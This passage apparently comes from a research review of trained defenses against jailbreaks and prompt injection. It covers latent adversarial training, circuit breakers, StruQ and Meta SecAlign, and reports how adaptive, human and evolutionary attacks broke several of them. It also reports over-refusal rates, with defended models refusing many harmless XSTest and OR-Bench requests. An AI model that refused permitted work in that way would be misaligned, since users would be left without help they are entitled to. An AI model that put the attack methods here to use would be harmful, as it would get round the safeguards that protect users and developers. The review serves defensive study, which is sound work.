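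Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper. Write the model as two parts, f, which turns text into activations at some layer, and g, which turns those activations into an answer. With L as the loss on a given answer, the attacker can pursue either of two goals:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

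In both cases, the trainer then adjusts the parameters to make the safe answer ỹ likely despite δ. An untargeted attacker succeeds by driving the model away from the safe answer, even into gibberish, while a targeted attacker has to elicit the specific harmful answer y. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training did about as well as targeted training under some attacks and much worse under others.

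They usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own bound, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B Chat). They perturbed only the prompt positions, not the answer positions. They report that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size strongly influenced the results. A developer who uses this method therefore has to choose these settings carefully, though they no longer have to list attack families.

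### What the perturbations add to refusal training

Sheshadri and colleagues included the control that R2D2 lacked, a model trained on the same harmful requests with no attack added. They generated the requests with a language model and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Their refusal training uses an away loss and a toward loss, as R2D2 does. They then added embedding and latent attacks to this training.

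They tested each model with six jailbreak methods. AutoPrompt, the only one not yet described, is an older token search guided by gradients. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, judged by an automatic grader built on GPT-4o. The rates for the two trained models are averages over three random seeds.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
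|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilled answer | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

GCG's success rate fell by 0.188 in total, and refusal training alone accounts for 0.158 of that. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate, so the perturbations account for the entire drop in that attack's rate. The perturbations therefore seem to have had a larger effect on PAIR than on GCG, though comparing only the first and last columns would give the opposite impression.

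The 0.110 gap between the two trained models on PAIR is unlikely to be noise, since each figure has a standard error of 0.010 across seeds. The rise from 0.089 to 0.143 is less certain, because the original model has only one score and no standard error. All of these rates are also somewhat uncertain because the grader may be unreliable. After checking by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it labeled successful may have failed.

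The Llama 3 comparison adds both kinds of attack together, so it does not show whether latent perturbations do anything that embedding perturbations would not. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat with embedding attacks alone, and that version was less robust on average than the one trained with both. They trained the same model with R2D2 as well, which used 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training, measured in forward and backward passes. Training with both attacks used 9 times as much compute as refusal training, and it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability.

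None of the six attacks exploits knowledge of latent training, although PAIR and GCG can adapt their searches to the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues did jailbreak their own Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively hard.

Their experiments on backdoors may be better evidence for the hypothesis than the jailbreak results. A backdoor is planted in a model during training so that a secret trigger phrase switches on harmful behavior. They tried to repair five backdoored models without knowing the triggers. For one of these models, a reward model trained to recognize safe answers scored the triggered responses at −12.9. Ordinary preference optimization raised the score only to −8.7, while adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. The other four repairs had similar results. The trigger phrase never appeared in this training, so the perturbations protected the models against an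 input the trainers could not have listed, although the trainers did know roughly what harmful behavior to look for.

### Embedding-trained models and rewrite attacks

*MixAT* (2025) runs a wider comparison, testing several attacks on the first 40 non-copyright behaviors in HarmBench's test set. The table gives the percentage of these behaviors for which each attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In PAP, a language model rewords a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, chosen to catch over-refusal, that the model answered.

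| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 98.0 |
| Embedding attacks | 30.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 48.4 |
| Latent attacks, released model | 22.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 63.6 |
| Latent attacks, retrained | 30.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 84.4 |
| PAP rewrites | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 84.4 |
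| PAP rewrites with embedding attacks | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| The same, with some GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 47.6 |

With 40 behaviors, each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, so differences of 10 points may be chance. PAIR also succeeded against the undefended model far more often here (67.5%) than in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests (8.9%). The two papers used different requests and test set-ups, so scores can be compared only within each paper.

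Like R2D2, embedding training stops nearly all attacks that use human templates and greatly weakens GCG, but it leaves the success rates of TAP and PAIR unchanged. Embedding training used no suffixes, so R2D2's weakness to rewrites can't be due simply to its use of suffixes. R2D2 adds tokens after the request and embedding training perturbs the request's embeddings, so both leave its wording intact, which may explain why both are weak to rewrites. The pattern is weaker on other models. On Qwen2.5 32B, embedding training lowered PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 65%.

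The latent-trained model that Sheshadri and colleagues released does much better against rewrites, which agrees with their own results. However, retraining with their public code gave a weaker model, and *MixAT* reports that the released model's performance could not be reproduced. On Zephyr 7B, one latent-trained version cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 27.5%. But that version scored only 22.9% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%, so it may have lost too much ability for its resistance to jailbreaks to be of much use.

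### Mixing text attacks with perturbations

Training on PAP rewrites alone has the opposite weakness from embedding training. It protects well against rewrites and not at all against GCG on Llama 3. *MixAT* combines the two by centering the embedding perturbation on a rewritten request. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of x and B the set of perturbations no longer than ε, the attacker may use anything in

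$$R(x) + B(0,\epsilon) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

By default, half of the training batches perturb the model's activations on rewritten requests, and half perturb them on plain requests. A simpler variant alternates between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed plain requests. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 25% of the time against the simpler variant and 2.5% against the default. The default's advantage isn't explained by it refusing more readily, because the simpler variant answered fewer of the XSTest requests (32.8%).

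The attacks used in training also need to be updated as the model changes. When the trainers instead generated them all against the base model before training began, the share of behaviors for which at least one attack worked rose from 25% to 52.5%.

PAIR and TAP are weak tests of generalization here because they belong to the same broad family as PAP. GCG is a better test. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, which is half its rate on the undefended model but three times its rate on the model trained with embedding attacks alone. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples gave the strongest defense against suffixes, lowering GCG's success rate to 2.5%. But it also increased training time on one GPU from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes, which erased most of the time saved by avoiding a text search.

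*MixAT* tests attacks transferred between models in a separate experiment, which implies that its main tests searched for new attacks against each defended model. The main tests are adaptive in that sense, but none uses an attack designed for the specific defense.

The last column of the table may matter most to a developer. The mixed method made Llama 3 refuse or fail to answer 60% of harmless requests that sound alarming. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of benign requests that GPT-4 had written for the test, but the released model answered only 63.6% of the requests in XSTest. These defenses probably look broad partly because they make models more likely to refuse requests in general.

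### Narrow perturbations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, looked for attacks that latent training misses. They compared four earlier methods on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using seven attacks and automatically scoring the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. On Llama 3 8B, targeted latent training lowered the score from 29.8 to 4.5 under GCG and from 21.2 to 7.8 under TAP. It also more than halved the score under an attack that translates requests into other languages.

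CodeChameleon, which presents the request as a programming task, scored 22.3 before the training and 19.2 after it. None of the four earlier methods lowered the attack's score by more than 4.5 points on any of the models. This is attack-family overfitting, even though the method was meant to avoid it and the trainers had not picked a text attack to train against. On OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, the latent-trained Llama 3 refused 38% of harmless requests, up from 10% before the training.

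Chen and colleagues blame the narrowness of the perturbations. A targeted attacker always pushes toward the same prepared answer, which is usually plain compliance, so the model rarely practices refusing in the middle of writing code or playing a role. Their alternative drops the target. The attacker learns 64 directions at once, adds each of them to the activations at layer 10, and measures the average shift this causes at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. If the columns c₁ to c₆₄ of a matrix C are these shifts, the attacker maximizes the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm satisfies

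$$\|C\|_* \;\le\; \sum_{k} \|c_k\|_2$$

with equality only when the shifts are all at right angles to one another. To make it large, the attacker needs shifts that are big, consistent across requests and different from each other.

On Llama 3, this training cut CodeChameleon's score to 8.3 and the over-refusal rate to 20%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of the perturbations, not their number, makes the model robust. They found that training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both beat targeted training with one direction. But they did not test 64 similar directions, so the gain from 1 to 64 could come from either number or variety.

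They do not specify whether they reran GCG and TAP against each defended model or reused old attack prompts. They also acknowledge that all these methods, including theirs, explore only straight-line directions around a model's normal state because they add a vector to the activations, whereas real jailbreaks may move the activations in more complicated ways.

### A theory of embedding-space training

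Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical account of why perturbing embeddings should protect against attacks made of text. They start from the same kind of simplified model as the theorem about suffix length, again with N examples in the prompt, and add an embedding matrix W. During training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last M raw inputs by up to ρ, which stands in for a suffix attack. They prove that

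$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. For a given W, a larger ε in training makes the first term smaller. Training inside the model therefore lowers a bound on the damage from attacks outside it.

The result explains less about jailbreak defense than it appears to. Training also determines W, and if the singular values grew in proportion to ε, the fraction would stay the same. If W stays fixed, the trained model's prediction shrinks toward zero as ε grows, according to Fu and Wang's formula. The bound is most favorable for a model that ignores its prompt, much as a chatbot could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. The theorem also covers only suffixes, not rewrites.

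Their experiments do include rewrites, and embedding training does better against them than it does in *MixAT*. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, sampling five answers to each attack and averaging the results. On Qwen2.5 7B, embedding training lowered PAIR's success rate from 46.2% to 15.2%. The model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 77% of the time, down from 91%. On Mistral 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 56% to 12.2%, but the win rate fell from 91% to 16%, so damage to the model may explain much of that robustness. There is no control with refusal training alone. Protection was inconsistent even among suffix attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the search method BEAST succeeded 18.2% of the time before training and 17.2% after it.

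The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang also added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to the training objective. With the penalty, Vicuna 7B's win rate rose from 37% to 65%, while PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16%. They present the better trade-off as support for the theory. But they also cut the weight on the safety term, α, from 0.5 to 0.1 in these runs, and that change alone might make the model more useful and less robust. Varying the strength of the penalty fivefold made little difference, which they attribute to the optimizer.

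### Changing the activations as a defense

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, use no activation attacks in training at all. They freeze the model and learn to turn some of its attention heads up or down. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens, and a model has hundreds of them or more. Each selected head computes a query vector q at every token, and the defense multiplies the head's output by

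$$a = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

where q̃ is a rescaled copy of q, d is its dimension, and w and b are learned. The multiplier always lies between 1/5 and 5. Training picks the 20% of heads to adjust at the same time as it learns w and b, and it rewards refusals of harmful requests and unchanged answers to harmless ones.

Obidov and colleagues tested five models with nine attack types, one of which was the plain request. The undefended models rejected 71.2% of these prompts on average. The training sets were tiny, with 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. After training on plain harmful requests, human templates and GCG suffixes together, the models rejected 96.58%. Training on plain requests alone gave 96.44%, GCG suffixes alone 97.18%, and human templates alone 98.32%.

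Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the variety of training attacks hardly matters. The models also weren't refusing everything, since they still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts after training on plain requests alone. Standard fine-tuning of the whole model on 30 examples also produced a rejection rate of 96%, but the models then answered only 25% of harmless prompts.

The nine-attack test appears to have used a fixed set of prompts, though. Obidov and colleagues ran a second test in which GCG and PAIR searched against the defended models, and the undefended models scored the same in both tests. That would make sense if the prompts in the first test came from searches against the undefended models. Suffixes optimized for one version of a model can fail on another for reasons unrelated to better refusals.

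The second test used models trained only on plain requests, so its results are directly comparable with the 96.44% figure. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that the five models failed to reject.

| Attack | Undefended | Defended, first test | Defended, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

Adapting the attacks to the defended models multiplied GCG's success rate by about two and a half and PAIR's by three. Across both attacks, the defended models rejected 85.23% of attempts. The defense still greatly improved resistance to PAIR using 15 plainly worded requests, whereas plain refusal training made models more vulnerable to PAIR in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. Results varied widely by model, with adaptive PAIR succeeding 7.7% of the time against Vicuna 13B and 27.7% against DeepSeek 7B. Both attacks were general-purpose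 searches that did not exploit how the defense scales attention heads.

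## Which trained defenses were later broken, and by what kinds of attack?

Many defenses scored well in their first tests but badly once other researchers attacked them. One possible cause is attack-family overfitting. Another is that the researchers searched more effectively within a family the model had trained against, which would mean the defense was weaker than it looked even against that family. Two controlled experiments from 2024 illustrate the difference.

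### A rule against one word

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters never to write the word "purple." Violations of this rule are indisputable, whereas most tests of jailbreak defenses depend on a judge's view of what counts as harmful. The team had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word and kept 285 for testing. They used preference optimization to make answers without the word more likely than answers with it.

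Before this training, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers to the test questions. Afterwards they never used it, but GCG suffixes made them write it at least 96.5% of the time. The training had included no attacks, so this first result shows only that training on ordinary questions gives little protection against a suffix search.

Kim and colleagues next generated ten GCG suffixes, attached one at random to half of the training questions, and continued training. The models then completely resisted ten new suffixes, which the team had optimized against the models as they were before the adversarial training. When the team reran GCG against the updated models, those models wrote the word on 91.3%, 100% and 92.3% of the test questions.

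The search did become harder. On one of the models, a fine-tuned version of the original Llama 7B, GCG needed these resources at each stage:

| Stage of training | Suffix length (tokens) | Search steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 |
| Preference optimization | 100 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 300 | 2,300 |

On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG did not succeed with a longer search until the team also changed the conditions of the attack.

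The models had learned to resist suffixes like the ten in their static training set. The suffixes that broke them also came from GCG, so this failure is not attack-family overfitting. R2D2, which kept updating its suffixes during training, reduced the success rate of new GCG attacks to zero on HarmBench's standard behaviors, at least with the search budget used there.

Kim and colleagues think their results cast serious doubt on whether training can enforce more complicated rules, but that doesn't necessarily follow. Although the rule against saying "purple" is simple to state, it conflicts with what the models learned in pretraining, where "purple" is often the right answer. It also has no connection to a broader idea, such as harm, that a model could apply to unfamiliar inputs. A model might therefore learn to refuse harmful requests more robustly than it learns to avoid an arbitrary word.

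### Static jailbreaks and one harmful topic

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied one real harm, helping a user make a bomb. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if human judges found usable detail that went well beyond Wikipedia. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 static jailbreaks from HarmBench covering many kinds of harm. They trained three versions on different proportions of attack data, with harmless data making up the rest. The table gives attack success rates in percent, some of which are lower bounds because the judges read only the most suspicious outputs.

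| Attack | Original model | 11% attack data | 15% attack data | 16% attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreaks | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten request | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Suffixes found by random search | 100 | 97 | 51 | 0 |

PAIR drew 338 suspicious answers from the original model and one from the three trained versions combined, and that one was a false alarm. Wang and colleagues were not surprised, because PAIR's jailbreaks resemble the static ones in the training set. The handwritten request is much less like the training examples, and it still worked on every version. Training reduced its success, so some protection carried over.

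The judges graded only ten outputs per model on the handwritten request, so the rise from 10% to 60% may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that more attack data helped against this request. The suffixes succeeded much less often as the share of attack data rose, though they may not have been entirely new to the models, since HarmBench's attacks include suffix searches. The model with 16% attack data produced one borderline answer, and Wang and colleagues think that further tuning of the attack might break this model.

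The handwritten request also worked at least 20% of the time on each of the study's seven commercial models. It may therefore have exposed a gap in what these models treat as harmful rather than a weakness specific to training on static jailbreaks.

### Circuit breakers

Training on attacks requires choosing which attacks to include. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this choice by training on harmful answers instead. They reasoned that every successful jailbreak has to make the model produce a harmful answer, and that the activations behind such an answer do not depend on the attack. Disrupting those activations should then stop all jailbreaks, including unknown ones.

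The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy alongside it. Both copies read the same text, and the trainer compares their activations:

$$L = c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big) \;+\; c_r\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Here h₀ is the frozen copy's activations, and h is the activations of the copy being trained. The text x_s contains harmful answers, and x_r contains ordinary conversations and other material that the model should handle as it did before.

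The first term penalizes the new model when its activations on harmful text point in a similar direction to the original model's. This penalty falls to zero once the two are at right angles, and pushing them further apart does not lower it. The second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values. During training, the first term's weight, c_s, falls to half its starting value while the second term's weight, c_r, rises from zero to the same level. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer and then produce gibberish.

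For models that already refused harmful requests, Zou and colleagues usually left the requests out of x_s and kept only the answers, to avoid disturbing the existing refusals. They also added refusal examples to x_r.

Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine kinds of jailbreak. Across all ten, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The training data contained no attacks, but they used static attacks from HarmBench to help choose the training settings.

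A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated one of the nine attacks, which perturbs the model's input embeddings. Their paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reports the following success rates in percent.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Improved search | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Improved search, any of 20 answers harmful | 100 | 100 |

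Part of the rise comes from a more lenient count, since the last row gives the attacker 20 chances at each request. The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The original test was therefore too weak, but the new one does not show that circuit breakers are worse than other defenses or that they have no effect. Schwinn and Geisler add that attacks on embeddings assume an unrealistically strong attacker for closed models and matter mostly for models whose weights are public.

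### Human conversations against four defenses

Attacks by people are a more realistic threat. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in conversations with experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). The first version used circuit breakers, and the second used latent adversarial training. The third, DeRTa, trained the model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start. The fourth, Cygnet, was a commercial model that combined circuit breakers with other controls on activations.

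Up to three people, each with at most 30 minutes, tried to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviors. They used a chat interface and could not see inside the model. A success counted only if another person and then GPT-4o confirmed it. The table shows the percentage of behaviors for which each attack succeeded. GPTFuzzer generates jailbreak prompts automatically.

| Defense | Human conversations | Any automated attack | GCG | AutoPrompt | PAIR | Zero-shot | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer |
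|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – |

The automated figures for Cygnet are not directly comparable with the human figure because they come from Zou and colleagues, who may have used a different system prompt.

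Automated tests ranked the defenses incorrectly. Cygnet looked safer than circuit breakers alone under automated attacks, but human attackers broke it more often. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training were less than two percentage points apart under the combined automated attacks and almost 24 points apart under human ones. DeRTa, by contrast, was already vulnerable to automated attacks. For 68.3% of behaviors, at least one of them worked.

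This experiment replaced both algorithms with people and single messages with conversations, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from human skill and how much from the number of turns. About 92% of the successful attacks used more than one turn, but the red-teamers were free to use several and might have succeeded with one if they had needed to.

It also gives no human success rate for Llama 3 8B without an added defense, so it is unknown how much each defense reduced that rate. One red-teamer found the latent-trained model harder to break than most, while another thought it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama 3. Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

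### Adaptive attacks on three defenses

The broadest re-evaluation described so far is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. The researchers attacked 12 defenses, three of which change the model's weights: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

They used two automated methods against these three. In the first, an attacker model reads how the defense works, sends an attempt, receives the reply and a score, and revises the attempt, for five rounds. It repeats this in 32 sessions for each item, and reinforcement learning then updates the attacker. The second is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task.

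The trained attacker jailbroke the model with circuit breakers on 100% of the HarmBench behaviors tested. The paper gives no figure for the same attacker against a model without them. Trained attackers nearly always beat the undefended models in the 2026 experiments on activation consistency training, so circuit breakers may have made this kind of attack little harder.

The other two defenses address prompt injection. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separate the developer's instructions from the data the model processes with reserved tokens, which they filter out of the data. They then fine-tune the model on examples whose data contains extra instructions it should ignore. Every handwritten injection they tested succeeded less than 2% of the time. They also tested two search attacks not used in training, TAP and GCG. On Llama, TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9%, but GCG's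 fell only from 97% to 58%, and they said that StruQ was not yet fully secure. The trained attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in every case tested.

StruQ's low attack success rates for handwritten injections also came from a narrow test. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out that the evaluations of StruQ and its successor, SecAlign, relied mainly on one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. When they varied both the original task and the injected one, existing attacks still worked on both defenses, and adaptive attacks worked better. A defense can therefore look strong because the attacks in the test all share one goal, even if their methods vary. The re-evaluation of StruQ kept the fixed phrase, so its perfect score also covers only one goal.

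*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of SecAlign. It builds training examples by inserting an unrelated instruction into the data that accompanies an ordinary instruction, without optimizing the insertion against the model. The inserted instruction comes at the end of the data in 45% of the examples, at the beginning in another 45%, and after a fake answer to the original task in the remaining 10%. Preference optimization then favors the answer that the model would have given to the clean input over its answer to the inserted instruction.

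Even so, the protection carried over from these simple exercises to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools to do office tasks and book travel. Static injections succeeded 14.7% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 1.9% against the defended version. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, however, the evolutionary search succeeded on 96% of 80 sampled AgentDojo tasks. A revised version of the Meta SecAlign paper acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

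### The case for searching during training

*The Attacker Moves Second* concludes from these failures and from earlier work on image classifiers that training on weak or pre-made attacks does not protect a model against an attacker who adapts. According to the paper, only training that optimizes new attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the loop searches. A low attack success rate on a static benchmark should therefore not count as evidence of robustness.

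The first part of this argument fits the evidence well, since training on ten fixed suffixes failed to protect the models in the Purple Problem against newly optimized ones. But none of the three re-tested defenses optimized text attacks during training, so their failure can't show that doing so would have helped. R2D2 did optimize them and is better evidence. It stopped almost all fresh GCG attacks but did little against TAP. Latent adversarial training also optimizes attacks during training, but it perturbs activations rather than text, and people still broke it on three-quarters of the behaviors.

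Adaptive testing has limits. A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense is sound, because a better attacker might succeed. On 29 prompt-injection tasks, mostly involving defenses that don't change the model's weights, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded on all 29. Automated attackers can also earn high scores without breaking the defense. In one run against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by exploiting a general habit of language models that had little to do with the defense. The researchers therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

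### Cost to the attacker

The re-evaluation assumes an attacker with a large amount of compute because its purpose is to test whether a defense can fail, not how hard it is to break. This is normal in computer security. But a defense that a determined attacker always beats may still stop casual attackers and slow down the rest. The paper describes filters that screen a model's inputs as useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the same reasoning applies to trained defenses.

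Its figures allow a rough estimate for Meta SecAlign. The static column gives the success rate of one fixed injection template in the researchers' own test.

| Model | Static attack (%) | Evolutionary search (%) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 58 |

An attacker allowed 14 queries would break about half of the tasks on the undefended Llama model. Against Meta SecAlign, the attacker would need 37 queries to break about 48% of them. The share is below half because 37 is the median for only the tasks on which the search succeeded. The defense made the attack take between two and three times as many queries, and made it seven times less likely to work for someone who copies a known template. Thirty-seven queries is still very few for anyone who can test attacks on their own copy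 of the model, and Meta SecAlign's weights are public. Needing that many queries would be more of an obstacle if every failed attempt risked detection.

GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model to which the researchers added no defense, did better than Meta SecAlign on all three measures. The researchers still expect that the search would break it too with a larger budget.

The increase in compute was greater in the Purple Problem. Attacking the adversarially trained model took 23 times as many search steps as attacking the untrained one, and each step took more compute because the suffix was 15 times longer. Whether that deters attackers depends on how much they value a successful attack.

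### Failures within and across families

The final break in the Purple Problem and the improved embedding attack on circuit breakers each came from a stronger search within one attack family. They show that the first tests were too easy, but not that training against one family failed to protect against another.

Breaking circuit breakers can't provide a clear case of attack-family overfitting, because they aren't trained on any attack family. *The Attacker Moves Second* groups them with defenses that train on adversarial examples, but Zou and colleagues describe training them on harmful answers and ordinary text. The later jailbreaks do count against the stronger claim that disrupting harmful answers works regardless of the attack. The human study can't provide a clear case either, because it deliberately left out defenses trained against a particular attack. Latent adversarial training,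 which trains against perturbed activations, comes closest to an exception. It resisted GCG and PAIR, but people still broke it through some mixture of a different kind of attack and greater skill.

Meta SecAlign gives clearer evidence of a failure across attack families, through a comparison within AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The 96% figure is less informative because the evolutionary search can write any text, including injections like those used in training, so it could have succeeded through better search alone. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues report these prompt-injection success rates on AlpacaFarm, in percent, for the 70-billion-parameter model.

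| Attack on AlpacaFarm | Undefended | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Static injections | 95.7 | 0.5 |
| GCG | 98.1 | 47.1 |

Training on simple insertions almost eliminated static injections and halved GCG's success. Substantial protection carried over to a held-out family, but far less than the model had against the kind of attack it trained on. GCG is also a stronger search, since it uses the model's gradients, and this could account for part of the difference. StruQ's results make that explanation less likely to be the whole story. TAP and GCG both search against the model, and both succeeded 97% of the time before training, but afterwards TAP was at 9% and GCG at 58%. (With both so close to 100% at the start, some difference in strength could have been hidden.)

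The narrow-topic study is the best case because a stronger search can't explain its result. The fine-tuned models resisted PAIR's automated search but then failed on a request that a person had written by hand. The study covered only one topic, with ten outputs per model, so it shows that such failures happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

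## Do models lose old defenses when they are trained against new attacks?

Developers often respond to a new attack by training the model on examples of it. This training might make the model vulnerable to older attacks it once resisted. To show that this happens, a study has to test the same model against an early attack family before and after training it on a later one. Several studies that discuss forgetting do not do this.

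### Replaying old attacks and rerunning old methods

After a model is trained against new attacks, a researcher can test its old defenses by reusing the old attack texts or by rerunning the old attack method to search for new texts against the updated model. A model can resist the reused texts and still fail against new ones, as happened with GCG suffixes in the Purple Problem.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks against each of four generations of Gemma, a family of open models from Google. The search kept the best prompt it found for each combination of strategy, text encoding and kind of harm. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of these prompts drew a harmful answer from the generation they were made for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did when replayed on the other generations.

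The low replay rates do not show that Google fixed the weaknesses, because prompts also failed when replayed on older models. Prompts found on the later generations worked on Gemma 1 no more than 7.9% of the time, although a search run on Gemma 1 itself reached 21.3%. Attack prompts seem to fit the quirks of one model, and changing the model spoils the fit. Replay can therefore hide forgetting, since old prompts may keep failing against a model that has become easier to attack by the same method. (A round of safety training changes a model less than a new generation does, so the gap should usually be smaller.)

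### Nine prompt injections in sequence

Sood and colleagues developed COPA, a defense against prompt injection that trains a model on a sequence of attacks. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 102 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to general cybersecurity prompts. They then trained it on nine variants of injection in order of increasing complexity, with 30 updates on each, and used six more variants only for testing. All the training changed a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model.

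The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt. A judge scores each answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and the update raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is safe, none scores above the average, and the prompt has almost no effect on the weights.

A buffer of 60 stored examples supplies the replay. Each example b consists of an injection x, a safe answer ỹ and an unsafe answer y. The trainer computes a margin, m, that measures how strongly the model prefers the safe answer, and uses it to set the probability of replaying that example:

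$$m_b = \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad P(b) = \frac{\exp(-m_b/\eta)}{\sum_{b'} \exp(-m_{b'}/\eta)}$$

The trainer therefore favors the attacks that the model handles worst, and η controls how strongly. With η = 1, an example with a margin of 0 is about 20 times as likely to be replayed as one with a margin of 3. The trainer recalculates the margins before each new variant and balances the replay across the old variants. One weakness of the margin, at least as written, is that it adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. A long unsafe answer has a low total probability under almost any model, so its example may get a high margin and little replay even if the attack still works.

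Sood and colleagues compared COPA with three other defenses. SecAlign trains the model itself, while LlamaGuard and DataSentinel use a separate model to detect injections. They also ran COPA with uniform replay, which samples all stored examples equally, and with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Backward transfer | Average performance |
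|---|---|---|---|
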